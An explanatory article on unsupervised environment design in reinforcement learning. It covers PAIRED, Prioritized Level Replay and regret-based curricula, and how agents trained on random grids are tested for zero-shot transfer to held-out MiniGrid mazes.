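# Zero-shot transfer to held-out mazes in unsupervised environment design

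## The maze task and the held-out layouts

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of reinforcement learning methods for training software agents in simulated worlds. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, collects a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In UED, an algorithm generates or selects training tasks as the agent learns, instead of using a fixed set. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* and ran what became its best-known experiment. They trained agents on small grids of scattered walls, then tested them in mazes that were not used in training.

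Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) note in *minimax* that most papers on UED use a version of this test. They explain that mazes are appealing because the distance to the goal and the number of obstacles roughly indicate difficulty, while the obstacles can be arranged in an enormous number of ways. The agent must also act without seeing the whole maze and cope with unfamiliar layouts, both of which are persistent problems throughout reinforcement learning.

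### The task

The mazes come from MiniGrid, an open-source library of small grid worlds that Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert, Lucas Willems and Suman Pal released in 2018. Each maze is a 15×15 grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves 13×13 = 169 cells for the inner walls, the goal and the agent. At every step the agent turns left, turns right or moves one cell forward. MiniGrid also defines four actions that have no use in a maze (pick up, drop, toggle, done). The agent can still choose them, so an untrained agent that picks among all seven at random wastes more than half its steps. An episode (one attempt at one maze) ends when the agent reaches the goal or the step limit, which is usually 250.

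The agent has no map, and in Dennis and colleagues' version it sees only a 5×5 patch of the grid and a number for the direction it faces. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) widened the patch to 7×7, covering the agent's own cell and the area in front of it. Three numbers describe each cell, so the larger view contains 147 numbers. An agent that has just backed out of a dead end may no longer see it, and without some memory could walk straight back in. The policy, the neural network that turns observations into actions, therefore contains an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries information from one step to the next. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, adjusts the network after each batch of episodes, making actions that led to more reward than expected more likely while keeping each change small.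 A full experiment takes hundreds of millions of steps.

Reward arrives only at the goal. In the version of Dennis and colleagues, an agent that gets there at step M, with a limit of T steps, receives

reward = 1 − 0.9 · (M / T)

and an agent that never gets there receives 0. With a limit of 250, arriving after 50 steps earns 0.82 and arriving at the last moment earns 0.1. Jiang and colleagues state the formula without the factor of 0.9, so that an arrival on the final step is worth exactly as much as a failure. For a quick agent the difference is slight.

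### Levels, teachers and the wall budget

Dennis and colleagues define an underspecified environment as a simulator with fixed rules and some features left blank, which they call its free parameters. In general these can change from step to step, like gusts of wind on a simulated robot. In the maze task, the free parameters are the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent's start, and they stay fixed for the whole episode. Filling in every blank gives one level. Even counting only mazes with exactly 25 inner walls, there are about 10^34 possible levels, so a training run can visit only a tiny fraction of them.

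The teacher is whatever sets the unspecified parts of a level or chooses among existing levels, and the student is the agent in training. A teacher may be a second neural network that learns to build levels, or a few lines of code that pick cells at random.

Teachers get a fixed budget of turns, often 25 or 50, and choose one cell for a wall on each turn. Choosing a cell that already has a wall does nothing, so a maze can have fewer walls than the budget allows. A teacher that picks cells uniformly at random places about 43 walls on average with a budget of 50, and about 23 with a budget of 25. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a random generator that draws a number between 0 and 60 and places that many walls. None of these procedures guarantees a route to the goal, and some random levels don't have one.

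Domain randomization (DR) trains the student on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution, so the teacher never adapts them to the student's performance. It is the baseline for every other method here. Dennis and colleagues objected that random blocks rarely form anything like a wall or a corridor, so the student gets little practice at the skills needed to solve a maze.

An obvious alternative is an adversarial teacher, which gets more reward when the student gets less. In a maze, such a teacher can easily succeed by sealing off the goal. The student then scores zero whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

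### Regret

Regret repairs this defect by comparing the student with what was possible. Write V(π, θ) for the average return of policy π on level θ, where return means the reward collected over an episode. (Training also discounts later rewards by half a percent per step, which the example below leaves out.) The regret of π on θ is

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

and a minimax-regret policy is one that makes its largest regret over all levels as small as possible:

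minimize over π: max over θ of regret(π, θ)

Two example levels each have a limit of 250 steps. In level A, the goal is 20 steps away across open ground. In level B, it is 100 steps away at the end of a winding corridor. A student that moves straight ahead takes the shortest path in A but never reaches the goal in B. Another follows the walls and needs 60 steps in A and 120 in B.

| | Return on A | Return on B | Regret on A | Regret on B | Largest regret |
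|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.928 | 0.640 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dashes ahead | 0.928 | 0 | 0 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| Follows walls | 0.784 | 0.568 | 0.144 | 0.072 | 0.144 |

Minimax regret selects the wall-follower. Domain randomization selects the student with the better average, which depends on how often each level turns up. If only 5% of random levels resemble B, the dasher averages 0.88 and the wall-follower 0.77. The wall-follower has the higher average once B's share passes about 20%. If a level C is added with the goal sealed off, every student gets a return of 0 there. That is also the best possible return, so regret is 0 and a teacher that seeks high regret gains nothing by building C. An adversary that minimizes the student's return would build C every time.

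Dennis and colleagues trace all three rules to ideas older than machine learning: random sampling to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the adversary to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and minimax regret to Leonard Savage, who published a paper on it in 1951. They also prove a guarantee for minimax regret that applies when every outcome counts as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of rewards within either class. Under these conditions, if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, a minimax-regret policy does too. Maximizing the average reward under uniform sampling does not guarantee this. In one of their examples, a policy earns 75 in each of five settings, all of them successes, while five rival policies each earn 100 in four settings and fail with 0 in the fifth. Uniform sampling favours the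 rivals because they average 80.

The maze reward does not meet the theorem's condition, because successes earn between 0.1 and nearly 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. A flat reward of 1 for reaching the goal would meet the condition. For these mazes, the theorem therefore gives a reason to favor minimax regret but does not prove that it yields an agent that solves every solvable maze.

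Regret is measured against the best policy for a single level, which only has to solve that level and may happen to take the correct turning at every junction. So even an ideal explorer, which has to find the goal before it can walk to it, will show some regret. Calculating regret also requires the best achievable return, which a training algorithm generally does not know. Methods therefore use a level score that is easier to compute and is intended to rise and fall with regret.

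### The test layouts

Zero-shot transfer is performance on held-out mazes without further training on them. During testing, researchers freeze the network's weights, so only the agent's short-term memory changes, and only within an episode. The usual measure is the solve rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal before the step limit.

The test began with six tasks in 2020. Jiang and colleagues reported results on eight layouts in 2021, and Parker-Holder and colleagues later reported results on twelve.

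| Layout | Form | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| SixteenRooms | fixed | a four-by-four block of small rooms with doorways between them |
| SixteenRooms2 | fixed | the same idea with fewer doorways |
| Labyrinth | fixed | a spiral |
| Labyrinth2 | fixed | the spiral, rotated |
| Maze, Maze2, Maze3 | fixed | branching passages with dead ends |
| FourRooms | generated | four rooms with gaps in the dividing walls |
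| SimpleCrossing | generated | straight walls across an open space, with gaps to pass through |
| SmallCorridor, LargeCorridor | generated | a set of dead-end corridors, one of which holds the goal |
| PerfectMaze | generated | a new maze each time, with exactly one path between any two open cells |

Seven of these layouts are fixed and were drawn by a human designer. Code generates the other five anew for each episode, according to the documentation of *AMaze*, a faster version of the task that Jiang and colleagues wrote for their *minimax* library. In the two corridor layouts only the goal changes, and it may be in any of the corridors, while in PerfectMaze the whole layout is new.

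The layouts test different skills. SixteenRooms has many doorways, so entering the wrong room rarely matters much; with fewer doorways, more choices lead nowhere. Labyrinth mostly requires persistence, because the agent has to follow a long spiral to the goal. Maze is a binary-tree maze, in which passages keep forking and never rejoin, so the agent has to back out of forks that end in a wall. The corridor layouts isolate the same skill, since the agent has to return from each empty corridor and try the next. FourRooms and SimpleCrossing, both from MiniGrid, are easier. Dennis and colleagues noted that nearly straight paths usually solved their own four-room test. PerfectMaze has no loops, so an agent that follows one wall will eventually cover the whole maze. It can be any size, and Parker-Holder and colleagues tried 51×51, with a limit of more than 5,000 steps, and 101×101.

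The split between fixed and generated layouts affects what a solve rate measures. Parker-Holder and colleagues gave each of five trained agents 100 trials per layout, which means 100 different mazes on PerfectMaze but 100 attempts at the same maze on Labyrinth. Results on Labyrinth vary mainly because the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution. More trials there give a more precise estimate of how reliably an agent solves that one maze, but they add no information about spirals in general. JaxUED, another fast rewrite of the task, relies more on fixed layouts. Its documentation page *maze dr* lists eight default test levels, all fixed layouts from the rooms, labyrinth and maze families, with ten attempts at each.

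Solve rate also doesn't measure speed. An agent that always needs 100 of its 250 steps has a perfect solve rate but an average reward of only 0.64. Papers do not always distinguish the two measures. Jiang and colleagues label their 2021 results table "mean test returns", but it contains entries of 1.0 for SixteenRooms. These entries are much more likely to be solve rates, because under their reward formula an average could round to 1.0 only if the agent crossed the rooms in about a dozen steps.

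### What "held-out" covers

A maze can be new to the student in three ways, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

A held-out maze may have more walls than the training levels had. Two of the original six tests changed only the number of scattered blocks, and one of them used 50. Jiang and colleagues later reported that the domain-randomization students in that experiment had trained with a budget of 25 blocks. Such a test level is more crowded than any training level but has no new kind of structure. Dennis and colleagues expected every method to handle it, and they generally did.

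A held-out maze may also be one that the teacher could have built but almost certainly never would. The four-rooms maze is the standard example. Two straight walls that cross in the middle of a 13×13 area take up 25 cells, and a gap in each of the four arms leaves 21 walls, which fits within even the smallest usual wall budget. But there are about 3 × 10^26 ways to put 21 walls on 169 cells, so a random generator has almost no chance of producing this one.

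The hardest case is a layout the teacher cannot generate. A perfect maze built the usual way, with a junction on every second row and column, needs 72 walls to fill the 13×13 area, and a spiral corridor one cell wide needs about as many. A generator capped at 25, 50 or 60 walls cannot produce either. The larger versions of PerfectMaze are also too big for the training grid.

How far a given layout is from the training distribution therefore depends on the wall budget as well as the layout itself. Sixteen rooms with one-cell doorways between all neighbours take about 45 walls. That layout cannot appear in training with a budget of 25 walls, and is very improbable with a budget of 50 or a range of 0 to 60. Two papers can therefore both report zero-shot transfer to SixteenRooms but test different degrees of generalization.

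The student's narrow view makes transfer easier in every case. The student sees only a patch of the layout, five or seven cells wide, and a patch of an impossible maze may look just like a patch of some training level. Dennis and colleagues used this to explain their results. Their learned teacher had never produced a full maze, but it had produced stretches of wall that looked like one from the student's position.

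"Held-out" mazes are excluded from training, but researchers can still use them to choose learning rates, network sizes and other settings. Dennis and colleagues tuned on separate validation levels: a different maze, a different labyrinth, a nine-room layout and grids with 5 and 40 blocks. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues chose their settings by average return on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze, three names that also appear among their eight test layouts.

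## 2020: PAIRED and the first transfer results

Regret depends on the best possible return for a level, which nobody knows during training. Dennis and colleagues trained another agent and used its return in place of the best possible one. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three neural networks. The protagonist is the student that researchers test at the end. The adversary is the teacher and builds the levels. The antagonist is the additional agent, a second maze-solver with the same design as the protagonist.

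### How PAIRED builds and scores a level

The adversary learns to build levels by reinforcement learning. It starts with an empty grid and picks one of the 169 inner cells each turn. The first pick places the agent, the second places the goal, and the remaining 50 can each add a wall. Each turn, the adversary receives the current grid, the turn number and 50 random numbers drawn anew for each level. The random numbers help a single network build many different mazes. The adversary gets a single reward for all 52 choices, after the other two agents have played the finished level.

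The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes on the level. PAIRED then computes

estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

and gives the result to the adversary as its reward. PPO updates all three networks, and the adversary builds new levels. With the maze reward and a limit of 250 steps, some typical cases look like this:

| Level | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Adversary's reward |
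|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route, solved by both (10 and 12 steps) | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.007 |
| Short route, solved only by the antagonist (10 steps) | 0.964 | 0 | 0.964 |
| Long route, solved only by the antagonist (150 steps) | 0.460 | 0 | 0.460 |
| Long route, solved by neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary gets no reward for sealing off the goal because both agents fail. It gets the most reward from the easiest level that the protagonist still fails, since a short route lets the antagonist collect nearly the full reward. In *PAIRED*, a blog post about the method, Jaques and Dennis (2021) explain this with a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that fails every level. Regret then depends only on how quickly the level can be solved. Once the protagonist learns the short route, the adversary's reward for it drops from 0.964 to 0.007, and the long route becomes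 the better choice. Repeating this process many times should produce a curriculum that starts easy and gets harder.

The last row of the table shows that the adversary earns no more for a solvable level that the antagonist can't solve than for a sealed one. The curriculum therefore can't advance beyond the antagonist's ability.

The preference for easy levels comes entirely from the bonus for speed. If every arrival earned 1 regardless of speed, failing a short route and failing a long one would produce the same regret. The bonus is also so steep that the maze reward falls outside Dennis and colleagues' guarantee about success and failure. Ignoring discounting, replacing the factor of 0.9 with any value between 0 and 0.5 would satisfy the guarantee's condition on rewards and still favour easy levels.

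Comparing the antagonist's best episode with the protagonist's average also rewards the adversary for levels where success is a matter of luck, even if neither agent is ahead. For example, if both agents reach the goal in half their attempts, with a return of 0.82 for each 50-step success, the true difference between them is zero. But with four episodes each, the antagonist will succeed at least once 94% of the time, and the estimate will average about 0.4. Dennis and colleagues found that this estimate was less noisy and better at rewarding difficult but solvable levels. *JaxUED* (2024), which describes the library of the same name, uses the same formula.

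The order in which the adversary placed things strongly affected the results. Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that moved through the grid cell by cell and chose agent, goal, wall or nothing for each. It could fill the whole grid with walls, but its students solved mazes with routes averaging only about 2 steps, against about 15 for the version above. They suspected that such an adversary, before training, builds too many impossible levels, which leaves the agents with nothing to learn. The layout rule may have contributed too, because placing the agent or the goal again moved it to the current cell. A network choosing at random would therefore usually leave both within a few cells of the bottom right corner.

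### What the two maze-solvers optimize

In the published algorithm, the adversary, antagonist and protagonist all train on regret. The antagonist's reward is the regret, and the protagonist's is its negative. Deducting the other agent's return all at once on arrival could have punished an agent for reaching the goal, so in the mazes Dennis and colleagues spread the deduction over the episode. They divided the other agent's best return on the level by the step limit and subtracted the result at every step. If the other agent's best return is 0.75, an agent loses 0.003 per step. It loses 0.15 in total if it arrives after 50 steps and 0.75 if it fails, so the deduction for failing is largest on levels that the other agent has solved quickly.

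They compared training on regret with training both agents on the ordinary maze reward. The ordinary reward produced students that solved longer mazes. They attributed the difference to noise in the regret reward, because each agent's reward varied with the other's luck, which it could neither observe nor influence. But the regret version did best on their validation mazes, and the transfer results below come from it. A year later, Jiang and colleagues described PAIRED with both agents trained on the ordinary reward, which is also how *JaxUED* trains them.

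### The equilibrium theorem

PAIRED's theoretical support is a result about where training could end up. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. The protagonist, the antagonist and the adversary are in a Nash equilibrium.
2. The antagonist and the adversary are jointly a best response to the protagonist, meaning that no other combination of antagonist policy and level would give a larger regret.

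Under these assumptions, the protagonist's policy is a minimax-regret policy. The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as one player, who maximizes the regret that the protagonist minimizes. This makes the game a two-player zero-sum game, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the protagonist's equilibrium policy makes the largest achievable regret as small as possible. The combined player can choose the best policy for any level it picks, so the antagonist's return equals the best possible return instead of only approximating it.

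The joint condition is strong, but a small example shows why it is needed. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist both cross open ground perfectly but can't follow a corridor, and the adversary builds only open ground. If only the adversary changes, by switching to corridors, both agents fail and the adversary still earns zero. If only the antagonist changes, by learning to follow corridors, it gains nothing because it never meets one. Nobody can improve by acting alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist still can't follow a corridor. The adversary and the antagonist would have to change together to expose that weakness.

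A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the PAIRED paper, asked how often such coordination happens and what training conditions it needs. The published appendix contains a weaker theorem that doesn't assume coordination. It shows that in any Nash equilibrium between the protagonist, antagonist and adversary, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist can always bring the regret to zero by copying the antagonist, and if the antagonist were ahead on any level, the adversary would switch to that level. The example above also satisfies this theorem, because both agents are equally bad at corridors. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how good the antagonist is.

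Neither theorem implies that training reaches an equilibrium. PPO improves each network in small steps while the other two are changing, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that such learning may not converge. Gur, Jaques and colleagues write in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) that it will often fail to converge. They add that if the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can't help the protagonist improve further. Later changes to the method, such as those in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), try to make training more reliable.

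Even at a perfect equilibrium, the theorem concerns the largest regret only over levels that the adversary can build. The adversary can place at most 50 walls, too few for a spiral that fills the grid, so a protagonist could satisfy the theorem and still fail Labyrinth. Only experiments can show whether PAIRED's training transfers to such mazes.

### The 2020 maze experiment

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with three baselines. The first, domain randomization, could place up to 25 walls, while PAIRED could place up to 50. The second, minimax, kept PAIRED's adversary but removed the antagonist, and the adversary's reward was the negative of the protagonist's average return. The third was a population version of minimax, with three agents and three adversaries, one of each drawn for every episode. This was their closest approximation to POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), an earlier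 method that evolves terrain for a simulated two-legged walker. They included the population version only in their measurements of training complexity, so the transfer tests cover PAIRED, domain randomization and minimax.

Dennis and colleagues trained five agents per method from different random seeds and gave each agent ten trials on each layout. Jiang and colleagues reported that the PAIRED runs lasted 3 billion steps. Dennis and colleagues chose settings by first keeping those that earned the adversary the most reward, then testing a limited number of these on the separate validation levels. For PAIRED, but not minimax, the search also covered whether to train the maze-solvers on regret and whether to replace negative regret estimates with zero, and the chosen version did both.

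The solve rates on the two hardest layouts were:

| Layout | PAIRED | Minimax | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED solved Labyrinth in 20 of 50 trials and Maze in 9 of 50. These samples are small, and the trials are not independent, because they repeatedly test the same five agents on fixed layouts. All nine successes on Maze could have come from one agent, and the paper does not break the total down by agent. The results are good evidence that PAIRED can produce an agent that sometimes solves these mazes, but much weaker evidence of how often a new training run would produce one.

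Minimax solved Labyrinth in 5 of 50 trials, which doesn't quite match Jaques and Dennis's later statement that only PAIRED could occasionally solve Labyrinth and Maze. Of the experiment's comparisons, the one between PAIRED and minimax best isolates the effect of the antagonist, because both methods used the same kind of adversary and placed walls the same way. They differed mainly in whether the adversary's reward took account of an antagonist. The comparison with domain randomization mixes the effect of a learned teacher with the effect of twice as many walls.

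The advantage was also large on SixteenRooms, but the methods differed much less on the easier layouts. All three did well on an empty grid and on a grid with 50 scattered blocks, although minimax was significantly worse on the blocks. Four Rooms is also simple, but Jaques and Dennis show a student trained on random levels that can't find the goal there because it hasn't learned to walk around walls.

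### Solved path length and the case for local structure

Dennis and colleagues also tracked the number of walls in each level during training, the distance from start to goal, and the length of the shortest route, which they set to zero if the level was unsolvable. Their main measure was solved path length, the length of the shortest route through the mazes that an agent had completed. With PAIRED, levels began with few walls and short routes and became steadily more complex. Solved path length rose above that of every baseline. Minimax and its population version did about as well as domain randomization.

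The route through a typical maze solved under PAIRED was about 15 steps long. Two random cells on the grid are eight or nine moves apart on average, and opposite corners are 24 apart, so this was longer than a random trip but far shorter than the route through a spiral that fills the grid. The measure depends on the teacher as much as the student, because each agent can complete only the mazes it receives. A student trained on random levels might be able to solve longer routes than the ones it was given.

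Dennis and colleagues credit the transfer results to the maze-like stretches of wall in the adversary's levels, which random placement rarely produces. With a budget of 25 walls, a straight run of five wall cells appears in about one in 120 random levels. The agent's view was five cells wide, so a student trained on such levels rarely saw an unbroken wall across it. With a budget of 50, such a run appears in about one level in five, so random placement is a poor source of long walls mainly when the budget is small, as it was for the 2020 baseline.

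The rest of the explanation is plausible, but Dennis and colleagues did not test it. Their evidence is an example level in which the agent's view looks like part of a maze. They did not count how often such views occurred under each method, or check whether the agents that saw more of them transferred better. The complexity measurements and the transfer scores also come from runs with different settings. The adversary's network had 128 filters (small pattern detectors) in one case and 64 in the other, and only the transfer runs trained the maze-solvers on regret. One NeurIPS reviewer listed the lack of detailed analysis of the results as a weakness. Another asked for more detail about the sequence of levels, and whether it could train agents other than the protagonist. None of the four reviewers asked how many walls the random levels had.

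### Flexible and population versions

The most probing review of Dennis and colleagues' paper concerned the regret estimate. The reviewer saw little reason to expect the antagonist to be any better than the protagonist, and if it were not, the estimate would be systematically wrong. The reviewer also objected that the paper did not explain how the two agents' learning interacts. The reviewer raised the score after the authors promised further experiments, and the meta-reviewer considered the concerns well addressed.

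Those experiments replaced the fixed antagonist, which might get stuck and hold back the whole curriculum. In the population version, every agent in a group plays each level once, and the regret estimate is the best return in the group minus the group's average. Several adversaries take turns at building. Flexible PAIRED is the cheaper form, with one adversary and two agents, A and P, whose roles are not fixed:

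flexible regret = max(R_A, R_P) − ½ (R_A + R_P) = ½ |R_A − R_P|

where R_A and R_P are the two agents' returns. The adversary earns half the gap between them, whichever is ahead. An unsolvable level still earns nothing, and the stronger agent on each level acts as the antagonist.

Both versions did worse than the original in the mazes. Their students solved shorter routes during training and transferred less well, though they still beat minimax and domain randomization on the hard layouts. Dennis and colleagues attributed this to the adversary being unable to coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing. But the new versions also base their estimates on one episode per agent instead of several, so a noisier reward for the adversary could also explain the result.

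The order was reversed when Gur and colleagues had an adversary assemble practice websites from parts such as text boxes, menus and buttons, for agents learning to fill in forms and book flights. The original PAIRED failed to learn, and Flexible PAIRED did considerably better. They attribute this to the early stage of training, when two separate agents get nearly equal returns and their difference gives the adversary almost no guidance, whereas the flexible estimate stays positive whenever either agent is ahead. Flexible PAIRED drops the fixed partnership in both tasks, so the loss of coordination alone can't explain which version works better.

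## 2021: replaying hard random levels, and the effect of the wall budget

PAIRED trains a neural network to build levels, but such a network adapts slowly to the student. Random placement needs no learning, and although most random levels are too easy or have little structure, a few are worth practising. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) finds those few by scoring each random level the student plays, then has the student replay the levels with high scores.

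*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) tested this on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark and on MiniGrid tasks with rooms, keys and locked doors. The test levels came from the same generators as the training levels, so the experiments did not cover unfamiliar kinds of layout. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on the held-out mazes. They also changed the method, combined it with PAIRED, and reported that the 2020 comparison between PAIRED and random levels had been uneven.

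### How PLR chooses a level

PLR keeps a buffer of levels that the student has already played, with each level's score and the number of the episode in which the student last played it. In each episode, the student replays a level from the buffer with probability p, the replay rate, and otherwise plays a new random level. Either way, PLR computes a new score for the level, and in the original method the student also learns from the episode.

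Two considerations determine which buffered level the student replays:

chance of replaying level i = (1 − ρ) · (share by score) + ρ · (share by staleness)

share by score ∝ (1 / rank of level i)^(1/β)

share by staleness ∝ episodes since level i was last played

The rank is 1 for the highest score, 2 for the next, and so on. Because only the order counts, the scale of the scores has no effect. The temperature β controls how strongly PLR favours the top of the list, with smaller values favouring it more. PLR includes the staleness term because a score reflects the student as it was when it last played the level. A level that was far too hard 10,000 episodes ago may now be the right difficulty, but its score won't change until the student plays it again.

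Here is a buffer of four levels at episode 1,000, with β and ρ both set to 0.3, the values that Jiang and colleagues list for the mazes in 2021:

| Level | Score | Last played | Share by score | Share by staleness | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | episode 990 | 88.1% | 2.5% | 62.4% |
| B | 0.30 | episode 960 | 8.7% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| C | 0.20 | episode 850 | 2.3% | 37.5% | 12.8% |
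| D | 0.05 | episode 800 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 15.6% |

Level A gets most of the replays. Level D has the lowest score but is replayed second most often, because the student has not played it for 200 episodes.

When the buffer is full, a new level replaces the level with the lowest chance of replay, but only if the new level has a higher score. Here B has the lowest chance of replay, so a new level with a score of 0.25 would not enter the buffer, even though it scores higher than C and D.

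In the maze experiments, the buffer held 4,000 levels. With the settings above, the top-ranked level would get about 61% of replays at any moment and the top ten together about 70%, while the remaining 30% would be spread across the buffer by age. No level stays at the top indefinitely, because each replay gives it a new score. Jiang's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, reprints these experiments but lists a temperature of 0.1, which would give the top level about 70% of replays on its own.

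On Procgen, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel found that choosing levels only by score, or only by staleness, gave considerably worse results than choosing them uniformly at random. PLR, which combines the two, raised the average normalized test return by 28% over uniform sampling. On MiniGrid, PLR raised the average return from 0.53 to 0.85 on a task where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, but only from 0.80 to 0.81 on a simpler task with up to four rooms. During training, the replayed levels gradually shifted from easy to hard, although PLR had no information about difficulty.

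### What the level scores measure

The scores come from a quantity that PPO already computes. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a value function V, which predicts the return still to come from the student's current situation. After an episode, PLR compares these predictions with what happened. The error at a single step t is

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward at that step, s_t is the student's situation, and γ is the discount of half a percent per step. Adding up the errors from step t onward, with less weight on later ones, gives the advantage:

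A_t = sum over k ≥ t of (γλ)^(k−t) · δ_k

The number λ, which is 0.95 in the mazes, sets how quickly the weights shrink. The advantage is positive if the episode went better than the value function predicted at step t, and negative if it went worse.

The original PLR score is the average absolute value of A_t. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel reasoned that this would identify levels at the edge of the student's ability. If the student always fails or always succeeds on a level, the value function learns to predict the outcome and its errors are small. The errors are large when the student succeeds only some of the time, because the outcome keeps changing.

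Ignoring the sign causes trouble in the mazes, where some random levels have no route to the goal. The value function receives only the student's narrow view, so at the start it cannot distinguish a sealed level from an ordinary one. If it predicts 0.4 and the student gets 0, the error is large, and PLR may keep sending the student back to an impossible maze. Jiang and colleagues objected more generally that this score does not correspond to regret and can favour policies whose results vary widely. They considered two replacements:

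positive value loss = (1/T) · sum over t of max(A_t, 0)

MaxMC = (1/T) · sum over t of (R_max − V(s_t))

Positive value loss keeps only the steps from which the episode went better than predicted. MaxMC, short for maximum Monte Carlo, replaces the latest outcome with R_max, the highest return the student has achieved on the level. T is the length of the episode. *No Regrets* (2024) describes positive value loss and MaxMC as the two most common substitutes for regret in this field.

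The table below compares each score with true regret in four simple cases. In each case, the value function exactly predicts the student's average return on the level, both scores are calculated at the first step, and there is no discounting. Every solvable level has a 50-step route, which earns a reward of 0.8 under Jiang and colleagues' formula.

| Student's record on the level | True regret | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
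|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 50-step route in half its attempts, otherwise fails | 0.4 | 0.4 after a success, 0 after a failure | 0.4 |
| Always arrives, but after 100 steps | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Has never arrived | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are zero for a solvable level that the student has never solved, which is where its regret is greatest. PAIRED's regret estimate is also zero when neither of its agents can solve a level. The two scores also don't account for a shorter route that the student has never taken.

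When the student succeeds half the time, MaxMC is the better estimate because it keeps the best attempt, while positive value loss depends on whether the latest one succeeded. But the student needs enough attempts for its best return to approach the optimum, as *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) points out. A new level gets its first score after very little play, so a level that the student solves half the time may at first look no more useful than a sealed one. The same paper notes that MaxMC only suits tasks whose reward comes at the final step, as it does in the mazes.

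MaxMC also has a small bias in the other direction, which in principle tilts replay slightly towards mazes with longer routes. *TRACED* (2025) specifies that R_max is the undiscounted return, whereas the value function predicts a discounted one. Even if the student plays a level perfectly and the predictions are exact, the score therefore stays above zero, at about 0.02 for a 10-step route and 0.13 for a 100-step route.

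Jiang and colleagues tried both scores in the mazes and chose MaxMC for PLR and for the two new methods described below.

### Robust PLR and the two-teacher theorem

PLR originally had no theory connecting it to minimax regret. Jiang and colleagues developed one by treating PLR as a game with two teachers, a generator that proposes new levels and a curator that chooses old ones for replay. They called this dual curriculum design. PLR has a random generator and a curator that looks for high-regret levels. PAIRED has a learned generator and no curator, and domain randomization has only the random generator.

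Suppose that a fraction p of the student's training comes from a curator that maximizes regret and the rest comes from random levels. Jiang and colleagues proved that at a Nash equilibrium

student's largest regret ≤ smallest achievable largest regret + 2 · (1 − p) · (range of possible returns)

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. At equilibrium, the student's policy has the best possible average return on the mixture of curated and random levels. No other policy does better on that mixture, including the one that would be best on the curated levels alone.
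2. Replacing the mixture with curated levels alone changes any policy's average by at most (1 − p) times the range of returns, because only that fraction of the levels changes.
3. The error can therefore enter twice, once for each of the two policies, and this accounts for the factor of 2.

In the mazes, returns lie between 0 and 1, and Jiang and colleagues used a replay rate of 0.5. The extra term is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is the maximum possible regret, so the theorem gives no guarantee for ordinary PLR. At a replay rate of 0.95, the term would be 0.1. It is zero only if all training comes from the curator.

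Robust PLR, written PLR⊥, updates the policy only on replayed levels. The student still plays new random levels so that PLR can score them, but PPO ignores those episodes when it updates the network. If the student replayed old levels in every episode instead, no new levels would enter the buffer. At a replay rate of 0.5, the student discards about half its experience and makes half as many updates.

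It may seem odd that discarding experience could help. Jiang and colleagues construct an example in which it does, and it is easier to follow with numbers filled in. There are two rare levels and a great many ordinary ones, and the student can choose among four policies:

| Policy | Return on rare level 1 | Return on rare level 2 | Return on each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
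| Specialist 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Compromise 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

To minimize its largest regret, the student should pick one of the specialists at random each time. It then averages 0.5 on each rare level, where 1 is possible, so its largest regret is 0.5. A curator that selects levels for high regret will alternate between the two rare levels. If the student trains only on the curator's levels, a specialist averages 0.5 and a compromise 0.3, so the student keeps using the specialists. But if half the training consists of random levels, a specialist averages only 0.25, because it scores almost nothing on the random levels, while a compromise averages 0.30. The student then switches to the compromises, and its regret on each rare level rises to 0.7.

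PLR⊥ as Jiang and colleagues ran it does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem's curator finds the level with the highest regret among all possible levels, while PLR⊥ scores only the random levels in its buffer, and its score can miss regret entirely. It also chooses 30% of its replays by age. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium and that replay depends completely on the quality of the levels the generator proposes. The theorem is a good reason to try PLR⊥, but the case for using it has to come from experiments.

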